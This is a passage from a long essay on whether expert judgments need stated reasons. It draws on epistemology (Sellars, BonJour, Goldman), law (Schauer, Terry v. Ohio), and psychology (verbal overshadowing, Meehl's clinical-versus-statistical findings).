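These cases fit the theory, but they could also be explained more simply by self-interest, since people who would have to put up with the trucks, or give up their sweetener, had an interest in believing that the risk was small. Margolis also chose the cases himself. Krimsky (1997), reviewing *Dealing with Risk*, objects that too much of the book is about getting the public to see risks as experts do. Krimsky argues that experts also need to consider the full range of trade-offs and to understand that technical and cultural ways of reasoning about risk may not coincide. Margolis's own account partly supports this objection, since he thought that in the most polarised disputes the experts, too, had come to see only one side.

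Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, draw a more general account of expertise from Margolis's work. They argue that careful analysis trains recognition, rather than mainly overriding quick impressions. An expert reviews her past successes and failures, and this improves what she recognises next time. She also relies on recognition to decide what to analyse. A doctor who never thinks of a disease is unlikely to order the test for it, however well she could interpret the result.

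On their reading, stated reasons help other people see the pattern. Kahan and colleagues find the same idea in Llewellyn, who thought that lawyers argue in the language of deduction but succeed by prompting the situation sense of other lawyers and judges. (They went on to test whether this training protects judges from political bias.)

On this account, recognition depends more on reasoning than "a-logical" suggests. A doctor may be unable to explain today's impression, yet it may be reliable because she has spent years working out explicitly why earlier ones were wrong. To do that, she has to find out which ones were wrong. An expert who never finds out could have the same feeling of seeing a pattern without the training that would make it reliable.

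### What giving reasons is for

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who cites Margolis, came to a similar view of moral judgment. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes how people react to a story about a brother and sister who make love once while travelling. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the siblings will suffer, though the story makes clear that they did not. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

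Haidt concludes that people usually reason about morals like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth. Their reasons can still influence other people, but chiefly by triggering new intuitions. His example is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used images and metaphors more than logic to get white Americans to see segregation as unjust. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way out of an intuition on their own, but thinks this is rare and happens mainly when the intuition is weak.

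In one of the studies Haidt cites, Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. This suggests that harm did not drive their verdicts. But the researchers had written the stories to exclude harm, the reason people most often give, so the results may not apply to ordinary cases, in which someone condemns a theft and can easily say who lost what. Haidt offered the theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. He also stressed that it describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should, and noted that following moral intuitions on public policy can do great damage.

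Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, two cognitive scientists, agree that people usually find reasons to support what they already think, but see a more useful role for those reasons. *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) summarises their theory, published in 2017, that people give reasons partly to justify themselves, so that others will regard them as reliable partners. People also use reasons to convince listeners who do not trust them enough to take their word, since listeners can assess an argument on its merits.

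Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce reasons, but demanding when they assess other people's. A person thinking alone will tend to look for support for a first guess. A small group whose members disagree but share some goals should do better, because each member's reasons have to convince the others. Mercier and Sperber report that discussion has improved answers to logic problems, forecasts and medical decisions.

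The two theories differ over what happens when the doctor tells her colleague that a patient's skin is grey. In Haidt's account, she persuades him by making him feel her alarm. In Mercier and Sperber's, he recognises that grey skin supports her conclusion, which he could do without feeling alarmed or even liking her. His agreement then provides some check on her judgment, whereas merely coming to share her alarm would not. Both probably happen. Haidt expects argument to achieve little when people begin with strong, opposed intuitions, as they often do about abortion. Mercier and Sperber reply that good arguments can change minds even on moral and emotional matters.

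In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci doubts their evolutionary explanation. He asks how a speaker benefits from a bias towards reasons for his own beliefs. The bias only helps the speaker spread what he already believes, whereas he would obviously benefit from making people believe whatever suited him. If he convinces everyone that he knows where to find food, there may be less left for him. Dogramaci concludes that the explanation is incomplete. But his objection concerns why the ability evolved, and people might be good at assessing each other's reasons whatever the answer.

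### Can reasons replace recognition?

Mercier and Sperber also think that assessing a reason is a kind of intuition. Stone (2022), in *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, explains that their argument follows Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Suppose someone accepts that a patient's heart rate is above 100, and that if it is above 100 the nurse must consider a more urgent level, but asks why it follows that she must consider one. You could add the premise that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. He can accept that too and ask why the conclusion follows from all three. He can ask again however many premises you add, so at some point he has to see that the conclusion follows.

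This argument seems sound, and it means that reasons, like definitions, cannot entirely replace recognition. But it does not make "I know it when I see it" as good a justification as a proof. Almost anyone can see that the conclusion about the nurse follows, while very few people can look at a chick and see that it is male. Breaking a judgment into steps replaces one act of recognition that few people can check with several that many people can.

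Breaking a judgment into steps does not always make it more accurate. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and a person gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the whole argument is correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An expert who is right 90% of the time at a glance does better. But a second person can check the steps. If she finds and corrects nine out of ten mistakes without introducing new ones, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the whole argument is correct about 98% of the time. A second expert can also glance at the case, but if the two disagree, neither can point to a step that shows who went wrong.

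So people can still ask for reasons, but the reasons must be steps that the listener can recognise. Experts may find it hard to give such reasons to outsiders. In remarks on Josh Blackman's blog (2011), Kahan suggested that experts share patterns that let them recognise what is true in their field, and that persistent disputes with the public may arise because the public doesn't share patterns that would let it recognise the experts' insight. A reason that convinces every other specialist may therefore fail to convince the patient or defendant it concerns.

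A reason can also seem good without being good. New Humanist's *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions?* (2017) reports Mercier and Sperber's view that rationality, in its narrower sense, is a property of reasons that people can intuitively recognise as good. But most people who hear about Linda feel that her politics are a good reason to choose "bank teller and feminist" over "bank teller", even though that choice can never improve their chances of winning a bet. They need a standard other than intuition, such as counting the women in each group or seeing who wins the bets.

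### Reasons found afterwards

A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and find the proof a year later. The proof supports the theorem as well as if she had found it first. Likewise, the grey skin that the doctor noticed only after making up her mind supports her conclusion as well as if she had seen it at the door. But it cannot show that she was justified when she made up her mind, because that depends on what she had to go on at the time.

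However, someone who has already decided may search only for reasons on one side. Margolis illustrated this with a list of 19 factors that the risk researcher Vincent Covello had linked to public concern. Margolis called the list a buffet with "something to suit any taste". A worried person can cite identifiable victims if a danger has them, or uncertainty, delayed effects or a threat to future generations if the victims are unknown.

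Suppose that people who think a chemical is dangerous can find a respectable reason 95% of the time when it is dangerous and 80% of the time when it isn't. Learning only that someone has found a reason then multiplies the odds of danger by 95/80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 54%. A listener who examines the reason may learn much more, but also needs to know what the speaker left out. For example, if a doctor tells a colleague about the nine cues she found but not the eleven she looked for and didn't find, the colleague will put the probability of serious illness at 91% when it should be 17%, even though everything the doctor said was true.

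Reasons found afterwards can also mislead people about the next case. If grey skin played no part in the doctor's judgment, a student who learns from her to look for it may miss patients the doctor would have spotted. A judge's reasons are a little different, because a judge can decide to follow them. Even if the description Stewart adopted in 1966 did not influence his vote on *The Lovers*, he could still have used it to decide later cases, and booksellers could have held him to it.

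## The case that a judgment needs reasons that can be stated

Reasons let other people hold a judge to his word. Some philosophers also think that a person who can give no reason for a judgment does not know that it is true, however often such judgments turn out to be right. Lawyers more often argue that officials owe reasons to the people they have power over.

### Sellars on observation

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set out the philosophers' view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in the "logical space of reasons" rather than describing what is going on inside them. Being in that space is a matter of "justifying and being able to justify what one says".

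Sellars applied this even to the simplest observations. He held that when someone looks at a tie and says, "This is green," the remark expresses knowledge only if people who say this in normal light are generally looking at something green, and only if the speaker knows that they are. He imagined a shop assistant who has only ever seen colours in daylight. Under the shop's new electric lights, the assistant calls a blue tie green, and he discovers his mistake when a friend takes him outside. He then learns to say that a tie "looks green" until he has checked the light.

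This seems to make learning impossible, because a child could know by looking that something is green only if she already knew her colour reports were reliable, and she could hardly discover that without looking at things. Sellars replied that her early reports did not have to be knowledge at the time. She can say "green" correctly for years as a trained response, and later remember those occasions and use them as evidence that her reports are reliable. In the same way, a trainee doctor's first hundred impressions might be correct without being knowledge, but once she can look back at what happened to those patients, her next impression can be knowledge.

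Sellars therefore requires less than he may seem to. The doctor with twenty weak cues can say that patients who strike her this way usually turn out to be seriously ill. That is a stated reason, although it is about her rather than the patient. She can give it without mentioning skin, posture or breathing.

### BonJour's clairvoyant

In 1980 another American philosopher, Laurence BonJour, described someone who lacks even that reason. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. *Spectrum Epistemology*, a thesis on the debate that followed, explains that Norman has no evidence for or against either this belief or his own clairvoyance.

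BonJour argued against externalism. Hauptli (2013) quotes his definitions of externalism and internalism in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Externalists think there must be a reason why a basic belief is likely to be true, but that the believer need not have any grasp of it. Internalists think everything that justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it.

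BonJour asked whether Norman believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no grounds for that belief. If he doesn't, he has no grounds for trusting an idea about the President that has simply come to him. An outsider who knew about the power could see that his belief about the President was no accident, but as far as Norman can tell, it would be luck if it were true. BonJour added that Norman might also have good, ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he had to bet something valuable on one of the two beliefs, it would be more reasonable to choose the one about the Attorney General, even if the clairvoyant belief was more likely to be true.

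The bet is the most persuasive part of the argument because it seems wrong for Norman to act on his belief about the President, even though the belief is well supported by the reliable power that produced it. *Spectrum Epistemology* takes the middle position that a belief supported only by a reliable process is rational but not justified. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo thinks BonJour's arguments do not seriously threaten externalism, because they rely on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible.

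BonJour later suggested that the two sides were partly discussing different things. Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes him as saying that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion." An externalist can offer another account of justification, but in BonJour's view it will not tell Norman whether he has any reason to believe what he does. (Externalists have replies, which belong with the case for relying on track records.)

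Most experts are not much like Norman. A chick sexer has spent months having her mistakes corrected, so she has good reason to trust her eye even when she cannot say what she noticed. Norman is more like an expert who never learns how earlier judgments turned out, such as a judge of obscenity.

### What Brandom grants to the other side

Robert Brandom, a philosopher who built on Sellars's work, conceded in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998) that people can know things they cannot justify. He called this the founding insight of reliabilism, the view that what makes a belief knowledge is that it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

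His best-known example was the chick sexer who can tell males from females without knowing how. Horsey notes that philosophers find the case interesting because it looks like knowledge without rational justification. Brandom went further and described an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones at a glance. She distrusts her first impressions and won't commit herself until she has looked through a microscope and run chemical tests, but her colleagues have noticed that her impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thought they could properly say that she knew a piece was Toltec before she was willing to say so.

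But he denied that all knowledge could be like this. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things may be as accurate as a person. But it does not believe that they are red, because it does not understand that red things are coloured, or that something red all over cannot also be green. A sexer who calls a chick male has to understand at least some of what follows, such as that it won't lay eggs. And if nobody could ever recognise themselves or anyone else as reliable, people would be more like thermometers, which respond accurately to their surroundings without believing anything.

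Brandom also pointed out that the expert's colleagues are reasoning. They infer that the fragment is Toltec from the fact that she thinks so, and the inference is good because she is reliable. They need a reason to believe her, even though she does not have to give one for her judgment. This is a good account of how a hospital can rely on a doctor who cannot explain her judgments. But the colleagues then need evidence about her past impressions, because they cannot judge her reliability from her confidence alone.

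Knowledge that the knower cannot give reasons for may be less unusual than Brandom supposed. A survivor of sexual violence, for example, may have a true and reliably formed belief about what happened to her but have blocked out the memories she would need to defend it. If knowledge always required reasons the knower could give, she would not count as knowing what happened.

### Schauer on the commitment a reason makes

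The pottery expert's colleagues can choose whether to accept her judgment, but people who lose a court case have no such choice about the ruling. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained what a stated reason does for these people in his article *Giving Reasons* (1995) and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009).

Schauer starts from the fact that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe it to others with high cholesterol, although something else may outweigh that reason. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.* (1957), a parent sued after a boy suffocated under a sand pile. The California Supreme Court rejected the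 claim that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that draws children in. The court's reasons applied to sand piles in general, so they also bore on later cases about sand piles.

Someone who gives a reason is presumed to accept it in later cases. Schauer compares this to making a promise, since other people will rely on the reason and it is unfair to ignore it once they do. A court can still depart from its earlier reason if the two cases differ in a relevant way, but it has to say what the difference is.

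The commitment also lets critics show when a court is being inconsistent. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court barred courts from enforcing agreements that kept people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it. In later cases the Court would not apply this reasoning to everything it covered, such as every use of trespass law by a racist owner. Schauer's readers can see the inconsistency because the Court stated its reason. The unsigned *Redrup* reversals committed the justices to so little that Leventhal could not tell whether they were being inconsistent.

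Reasons also help people contest a decision. *Secret Reason-Giving*, an article about government decisions, explains that published reasons let higher courts and the public assess a ruling, and may deter officials from abusing their power. Someone who has lost a case can use the reasons to decide whether to appeal. Katz and Zamir (2025) report that lawyers also expect writing reasons to make judges think harder and stay closer to the law, but note that many judicial decisions come without reasons.

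Schauer's argument does not assume that the stated reason produced the decision. He thinks that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, because judges reach results partly on grounds of justice or good policy and then write opinions in the language of legal rules. Such a reason can still bind the court in later cases, which makes the court more consistent but does not make it right. If a doctor cites a patient's grey skin as the reason for her decision, she can be held to that reason when the next grey patient arrives, and if skin colour is a poor sign of illness in her hospital, she will make the same mistake again.

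Giving a reason can also create problems for the court, which cannot foresee every case the reason will cover and so may prefer to say as little as possible. The legal system also does without reasons when they would take too long or serve little purpose. A trial judge, for example, can answer an objection with "sustained". Juries convict people of murder without explaining why, partly because twelve jurors would struggle to agree on an explanation and partly to keep outsiders from examining how they reached a verdict. Under a general duty to give reasons, these unexplained verdicts would be unacceptable, although they are one of the oldest parts of criminal justice.

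Having to write reasons can also change a judge's mind. Mark Tushnet, in an essay in *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection honouring Schauer, discusses judges who say that an opinion they first favoured "won't write". He suspects that they could reach the result they wanted only by making an exception to a rule, and could not state the exception without causing trouble in other cases. Writing the opinion has helped if it made them give up a prejudice, but it has made the decision worse if they had recognised something important that the rule left out.

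Tushnet accepts such losses as a consequence of having rules. His example is officials who grant permits for demonstrations. A hostile crowd is a real reason for concern, but if a supreme court keeps finding that officials exaggerate the danger, it may do better to tell them to ignore hostile crowds altogether. They will then get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right, but make fewer mistakes overall. The same reasoning could support a rule against acting on hunches, even if some hunches are accurate.

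### *Terry v. Ohio*

American law has had such a rule for the police since 1968. Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio* describes how the case began. In October 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed John Terry and Richard Chilton on a street corner. He watched them take turns walking past a jeweller's window, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down their clothing and found guns on Terry and Chilton.

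McFadden had been a policeman for 39 years. He told the court that he could not say exactly what had first drawn his attention to the two men, only that they did not look right to him. Searching them at that moment would have been illegal.

In *Terry v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may pat down their outer clothing on reasonable suspicion that they are armed and dangerous. This takes less evidence than an arrest, but the suspicion must rest on "specific and articulable facts" and not merely on a hunch. Chief Justice Warren, who had doubted that Stewart's phrase was any clearer than "obscenity", wrote the opinion. Warren thought McFadden met the standard by the time he acted. Walking past a shop and looking in the window is innocent, but a dozen trips and a conference with a third man suggested that the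 men were planning a crime.

Under this standard, an officer may judge from many weak cues and use experience to interpret them, but must be able to name enough of them for a judge to decide whether they justified the stop. McFadden's first impression was still useful because it made him keep watching, and what he saw gave him his reasons. Other officers can likewise use a hunch to decide where to look, but they need reasons they can state before they search anyone.

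Such a rule reduces accuracy somewhat when an officer can name only a fraction of the cues he responds to. The doctor's twenty weak cues show how large the loss might be. Suppose the cues are independent and half her patients are seriously ill. If she makes the best use of all twenty, she calls a patient seriously ill when at least twelve are present, and is right about 76% of the time. If she may use only the three she can name, she does best by requiring at least two of them, and is right about 61% of the time.

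Craig Lerner, a law professor, made this kind of objection in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches* (2006). He argued that courts wrongly treat intuition as the opposite of reason, even though an experienced officer's intuition may take in more information than he can report. Lerner also doubted that the rule stops officers from acting on hunches. He expected them to act anyway and come up with suitable facts when they testified. If so, courts would be rewarding officers for describing their suspicions well rather than for having good ones. He thought courts could defer somewhat to police intuition and still protect the public.

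Another essay in the Schauer collection, by John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser, gives a general reason to expect what Lerner describes. They argue that wherever the law draws a line, people adjust their behaviour to it. For instance, if the law punishes lies but not misleading truths, people will tell more misleading truths. By the same logic, if courts accept stops that officers support with specific facts, officers have an incentive to supply such facts, whether or not they prompted the stop.

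### Which grounds predicted a weapon

New York City police officers filled in a form after each stop, ticking boxes for the circumstances that had made them suspicious, which left an unusually good record of their stated reasons. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff analysed about three million of these stops made over five years. They focused on stops where the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon, because the search then showed whether the suspicion was correct.

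They used the recorded circumstances and details such as the time and place to estimate the chance that each search would find a weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance was below 1%. Officers had ticked boxes for those stops too, so stating grounds on the form did not guarantee that the suspicion was well supported. Black and Hispanic people were especially likely to be stopped when the chance of finding a weapon was low. The researchers traced this partly to police having a lower threshold for stopping anyone in high-crime, mostly minority areas, and partly to a lower threshold for stopping minorities than white people in similar situations.

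A few grounds did predict weapons. The researchers did nearly as well as their full model by using a simple score, with three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights or sounds of criminal activity. "Furtive movements", one of the boxes that officers ticked most often, added no points.

| Ground on the officer's form | Points in the simple score |
|---|---|
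| Suspicious object | 3 |
| Suspicious bulge | 1 |
| Sights or sounds of criminal activity | 1 |
| Furtive movements, and the other circumstances on the form | 0 |

Using the full model, the police could have found most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to find one. Those stops must have been more than fifteen times as likely to find a weapon as the rest, since they accounted for at least half of the weapons and the other 94% for no more than half.

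This evidence supports Lerner's complaint that words that carry little information can satisfy the law. But the useful grounds were mostly things another person could have seen, such as an object or a bulge, whereas "furtive movements" is close to saying that someone did not look right. If officers often ticked that box when they were acting on a hunch, their hunches were not very good.

The data cannot settle this, because the form had no box for a hunch. An accurate officer and an inaccurate one may both have ticked "furtive movements", and the average for that box would hide the difference. The records also leave out armed people whom the police did not stop. Officers filled in the form afterwards, so an officer who had just found a knife may have been more likely to tick "suspicious object", which would make that ground look more predictive than it was.

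A court could use these results without trusting hunches or accepting every specific fact. It could ask whether the officer's stated ground had predicted weapons in earlier stops. *Terry* does not require this, even though a ground can have almost no value as evidence when it is specific and sincere.

### Whether explaining spoils a judgment

Lerner objected that some good judgments come without reasons. Another objection is that asking for reasons makes a judgment worse. The most famous evidence for this concerns strawberry jam.

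In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very bad. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The ratings of the students who had not analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the students who had analysed their reasons, the average was 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons when choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

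Wilson and Schooler thought that people write down whatever is easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then rate the jam on that basis. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), a technical report on a model built to judge without explaining, describes the effect as a change in which features a person attends to. The doctor who can name only three cues faces the same danger if writing them down makes her forget the other seventeen.

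But the study was small, and its subjects were not experts. Whether they became less accurate is also debatable. A student who prefers a jam that the experts disliked has not made a mistake the way a doctor has when she sends a dying patient home. The course experiment has a similar problem, since a course that suited most earlier students might not suit a student in the experiment.

A witness's choice from a line-up can be right or wrong. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some of them then described the robber's face in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

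In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment using procedures they had fixed in advance (Alogna et al.). They found that the effect was real, but that its size depended on timing.

| When people described the robber | Laboratories | Fall in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with the line-up 20 minutes later | 31 | 4 percentage points |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 22 | 16 percentage points |

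Describing a face shortly before trying to recognise it harmed recognition considerably more than describing it early. The police cannot simply put off asking for a description, because they may need one to find a suspect, but they can ask for it promptly and leave some time before the line-up.

The robber was always in the experiment's line-up, so the researchers could not tell whether describing him had made people worse at recognising him or only more cautious about choosing anyone. More cautious people might also have picked fewer innocent men when the robber was absent. The witnesses also wrote down what the robber looked like rather than why they thought a particular man was the robber, so the results apply only indirectly to a judge or doctor explaining a decision.

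### Asking for reasons after the judgment

In both the jam and the robbery experiments, people put something into words before they made their judgment. If they had recorded the judgment first, an explanation could not have altered it. That order is easy to arrange in some settings. A hospital could record a doctor's first impression as a number, as the Basel researchers did, then ask for her reasons and let her enter a second number if explaining them changed her mind. After a few thousand patients, the staff could see which number was more accurate.

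Recording the judgment first does not fully protect it, because people who know they will have to explain themselves may choose whatever is easiest to defend. But in a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided. Asking for reasons without warning therefore doesn't influence the judgment, but it is likely to produce a one-sided case for it.

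The order of questions can matter for a learned system too. Ding and colleagues' model, Bongard, gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no explanation. In its final version, the part of the model that reads the case also reads the instructions for all the questions in the same request, so adding a question about reasons could change the original answer. A user can avoid this by asking for reasons in a separate request after getting the first answer, although the reply may not show what produced that answer.

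It also matters whether the person giving reasons already knows how the case turned out. A New York officer who filled in the form after a search knew whether he had found a weapon. If he had instead radioed in his grounds after deciding to make the stop but before searching, his explanation could not have affected whom he chose to stop, and he could not have adjusted it to fit what he found.

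## The case that a good record is enough

If a hospital recorded a doctor's first impression of every patient and later checked what happened to them, it would soon know how often she was right, even if she never explained her impressions. Some philosophers think accuracy is all her judgments need to be justified. On this view, an accurate doctor would be justified in thinking the next patient seriously ill even if she could give no reasons, though her colleagues might still want reasons to learn from.

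### Reliable processes

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this view its best-known form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs, while those they regard as good, such as seeing, remembering and reasoning carefully, mostly produce true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The process does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes at close range.

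On this view, the accuracy of the doctor's process justifies her judgments, and her track record is only evidence of that accuracy. She could have been just as accurate, and just as justified, before anyone recorded her results.

Goldman listed "mere hunch" among the unreliable ways of forming beliefs, but an expert's impression can feel like a hunch and still come from a reliable process. The philosopher Richard Feldman imagines a novice and an expert bird-watcher who see the same bird land on a branch and immediately believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice has jumped to the conclusion out of excitement, while the expert has recognised the bird. A reliabilist can say that only the expert is justified, though both are right and neither has given a reason. Since they may feel equally sure, the way to tell them apart is to check how accurately they identify other birds.

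William Alston's distinction between being justified and showing that one is justified supports the same conclusion. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, he describes someone who believes there is milk on the table because they can see it. That person is justified even if they have done nothing to show that the milk is there.

Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, used the distinction against Keith Lehrer, who held that a person cannot justifiably believe something is red just because it looks red. Lehrer thought the person also needs information that the light is normal and that they are not hallucinating. Alston agreed that conditions have to be normal, but asked why the person has to know that they are. Such information would justify a second belief, that the first belief is justified. Sellars made a demand similar to Lehrer's when he said the shop assistant must know that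 his colour reports are reliable.

Alston also suggested why the demand seems reasonable. The philosopher Bruce Aune had written that clear-headed people never accept a claim without considering who made it and under what conditions. Alston replied that Aune was describing what would justify other people in accepting the claim. The doctor may therefore be justified in her belief about a patient before her colleague is justified in accepting it.

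The essay *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that this distinction saves rationalists from scepticism only by making them rely on faith. The objection is serious if nobody can show that a way of forming beliefs is accurate. It is less serious for the doctor, because the hospital can check her impressions even if she can't.

BonJour's clairvoyant, who has an accurate power but no evidence of it, is a harder case for reliabilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found accurate or inaccurate. Clairvoyance resembles disreputable powers such as telekinesis, so people call the clairvoyant's belief unjustified even when they are told that his power never fails. This explains their reaction but doesn't show that it is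 correct. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a judgment made without conscious inference must come from an ability that developed through both learning and inborn constraints. A chick sexer's ability seems to meet this condition, but a power that appeared suddenly does not.

### Which record to count

Even if the doctor does not need to know that she is accurate, someone has to know it before the hospital can rely on her. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, though she has no evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many readings she infers that the gauge is accurate. She would have reached the same conclusion if the needle had been stuck. A hospital would make Roxanne's mistake if it counted the doctor's impression as correct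 whenever she went on to write "seriously ill" in the notes. It needs to check her impressions against an outcome that someone else can observe, such as whether the patient died within a month.

The hospital also has to decide which cases to count. Suppose 900 of a doctor's last 1,000 impressions were correct, and a child comes in with a rash.

| Past cases | Impressions | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
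| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Adults | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Children | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Children with a rash | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The overall figure of 90% would badly mislead this child's parents. The last row describes the most similar cases, but there are so few of them that her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. For children in general, the range is about 44% to 64%.

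Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Goldman raised it against his own theory. A process described so narrowly that it has happened only once has either a perfect record or a completely bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reliabilists look to psychology for the right description. Lyons would include everything that systematically affects how the mind handles the case, such as the lighting and how the person's attention is spread. Others rely on ordinary speech. When Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, the viewers largely agreed on which verb described how each character had reached theirs.

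Goldman has also argued that the problem is not limited to beliefs. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique works, even if he can't describe it. This seems true, but he can't use the 80% to decide whether to bet on her next shot if it's from the halfway line.

A hospital can reduce the problem by choosing its categories before it looks at the results, and by updating the figures, since a doctor may improve or get worse. But it still needs a reason for separating children from adults rather than, say, Monday patients from Tuesday patients. Relying on a record spares the doctor from explaining her judgment, but someone still has to explain why her past cases are a good guide to this one.

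### When people can earn a good record

Years of practice do not guarantee a good record. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions seemed to work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed about when to trust an expert. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

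Chick sexing meets both conditions. The anatomy varies, but it differs between the sexes in ways that people can learn, and a trainer corrects mistakes straight away. Firefighting, which Klein studied, probably meets them too. Fires behave in fairly regular ways, and a commander can see within minutes whether the water is working. Experienced commanders told Klein and his colleagues that they rarely compared options. They said they recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan and carried it out if they could imagine it working. These findings came mostly from interviews, so they are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they are right.

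Picking shares fails the first condition. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes analysing eight years of results for 25 advisers at an investment firm. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to do well each year. He ranked the advisers for each year and correlated the rankings for every pair of years. The average correlation was 0.01, practically zero. The advisers had plenty of feedback, but they could learn little from it because share prices already reflect most of what people know.

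An expert can also learn the wrong lesson if her judgments affect the outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he was giving them the disease. Conversely, if a doctor's alarm gets a patient into intensive care and the treatment saves him, her alarm will count as a mistake in a record based on deaths.

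A person can meet the conditions for some parts of a job but not others. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn how the patient is doing ten years later. If so, she could be very good at choosing what to say next but poor at predicting who will recover.

### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists have tested predictions of that second kind for decades. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and psychotherapist, reviewed about twenty studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Each study compared experts' predictions with those of a simple formula, on questions such as how well students would do or whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. In almost every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were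 about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts clearly did better in only eight studies.

The experts often lost even though they had more information, such as an interview. One reason is that people do not always judge the same case the same way. The doctor with twenty weak cues is right about 76% of the time when she makes the best use of all of them. If tiredness or distraction reverses one verdict in ten, her accuracy falls to about 70%. A formula that used only fifteen of the cues but never made such reversals would be right about 73% of the time.

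Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. If the formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert knows he has just broken his leg, the expert should ignore the formula. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and they lose more accuracy by overruling the formula than they gain.

These results are awkward for anyone who defends experts' unexplained judgments by their record. If a good record is enough, a better record should count for more, and the formula often has the better record. The formula also has something like reasons, since anyone can see which factors it uses and how much weight each gets.

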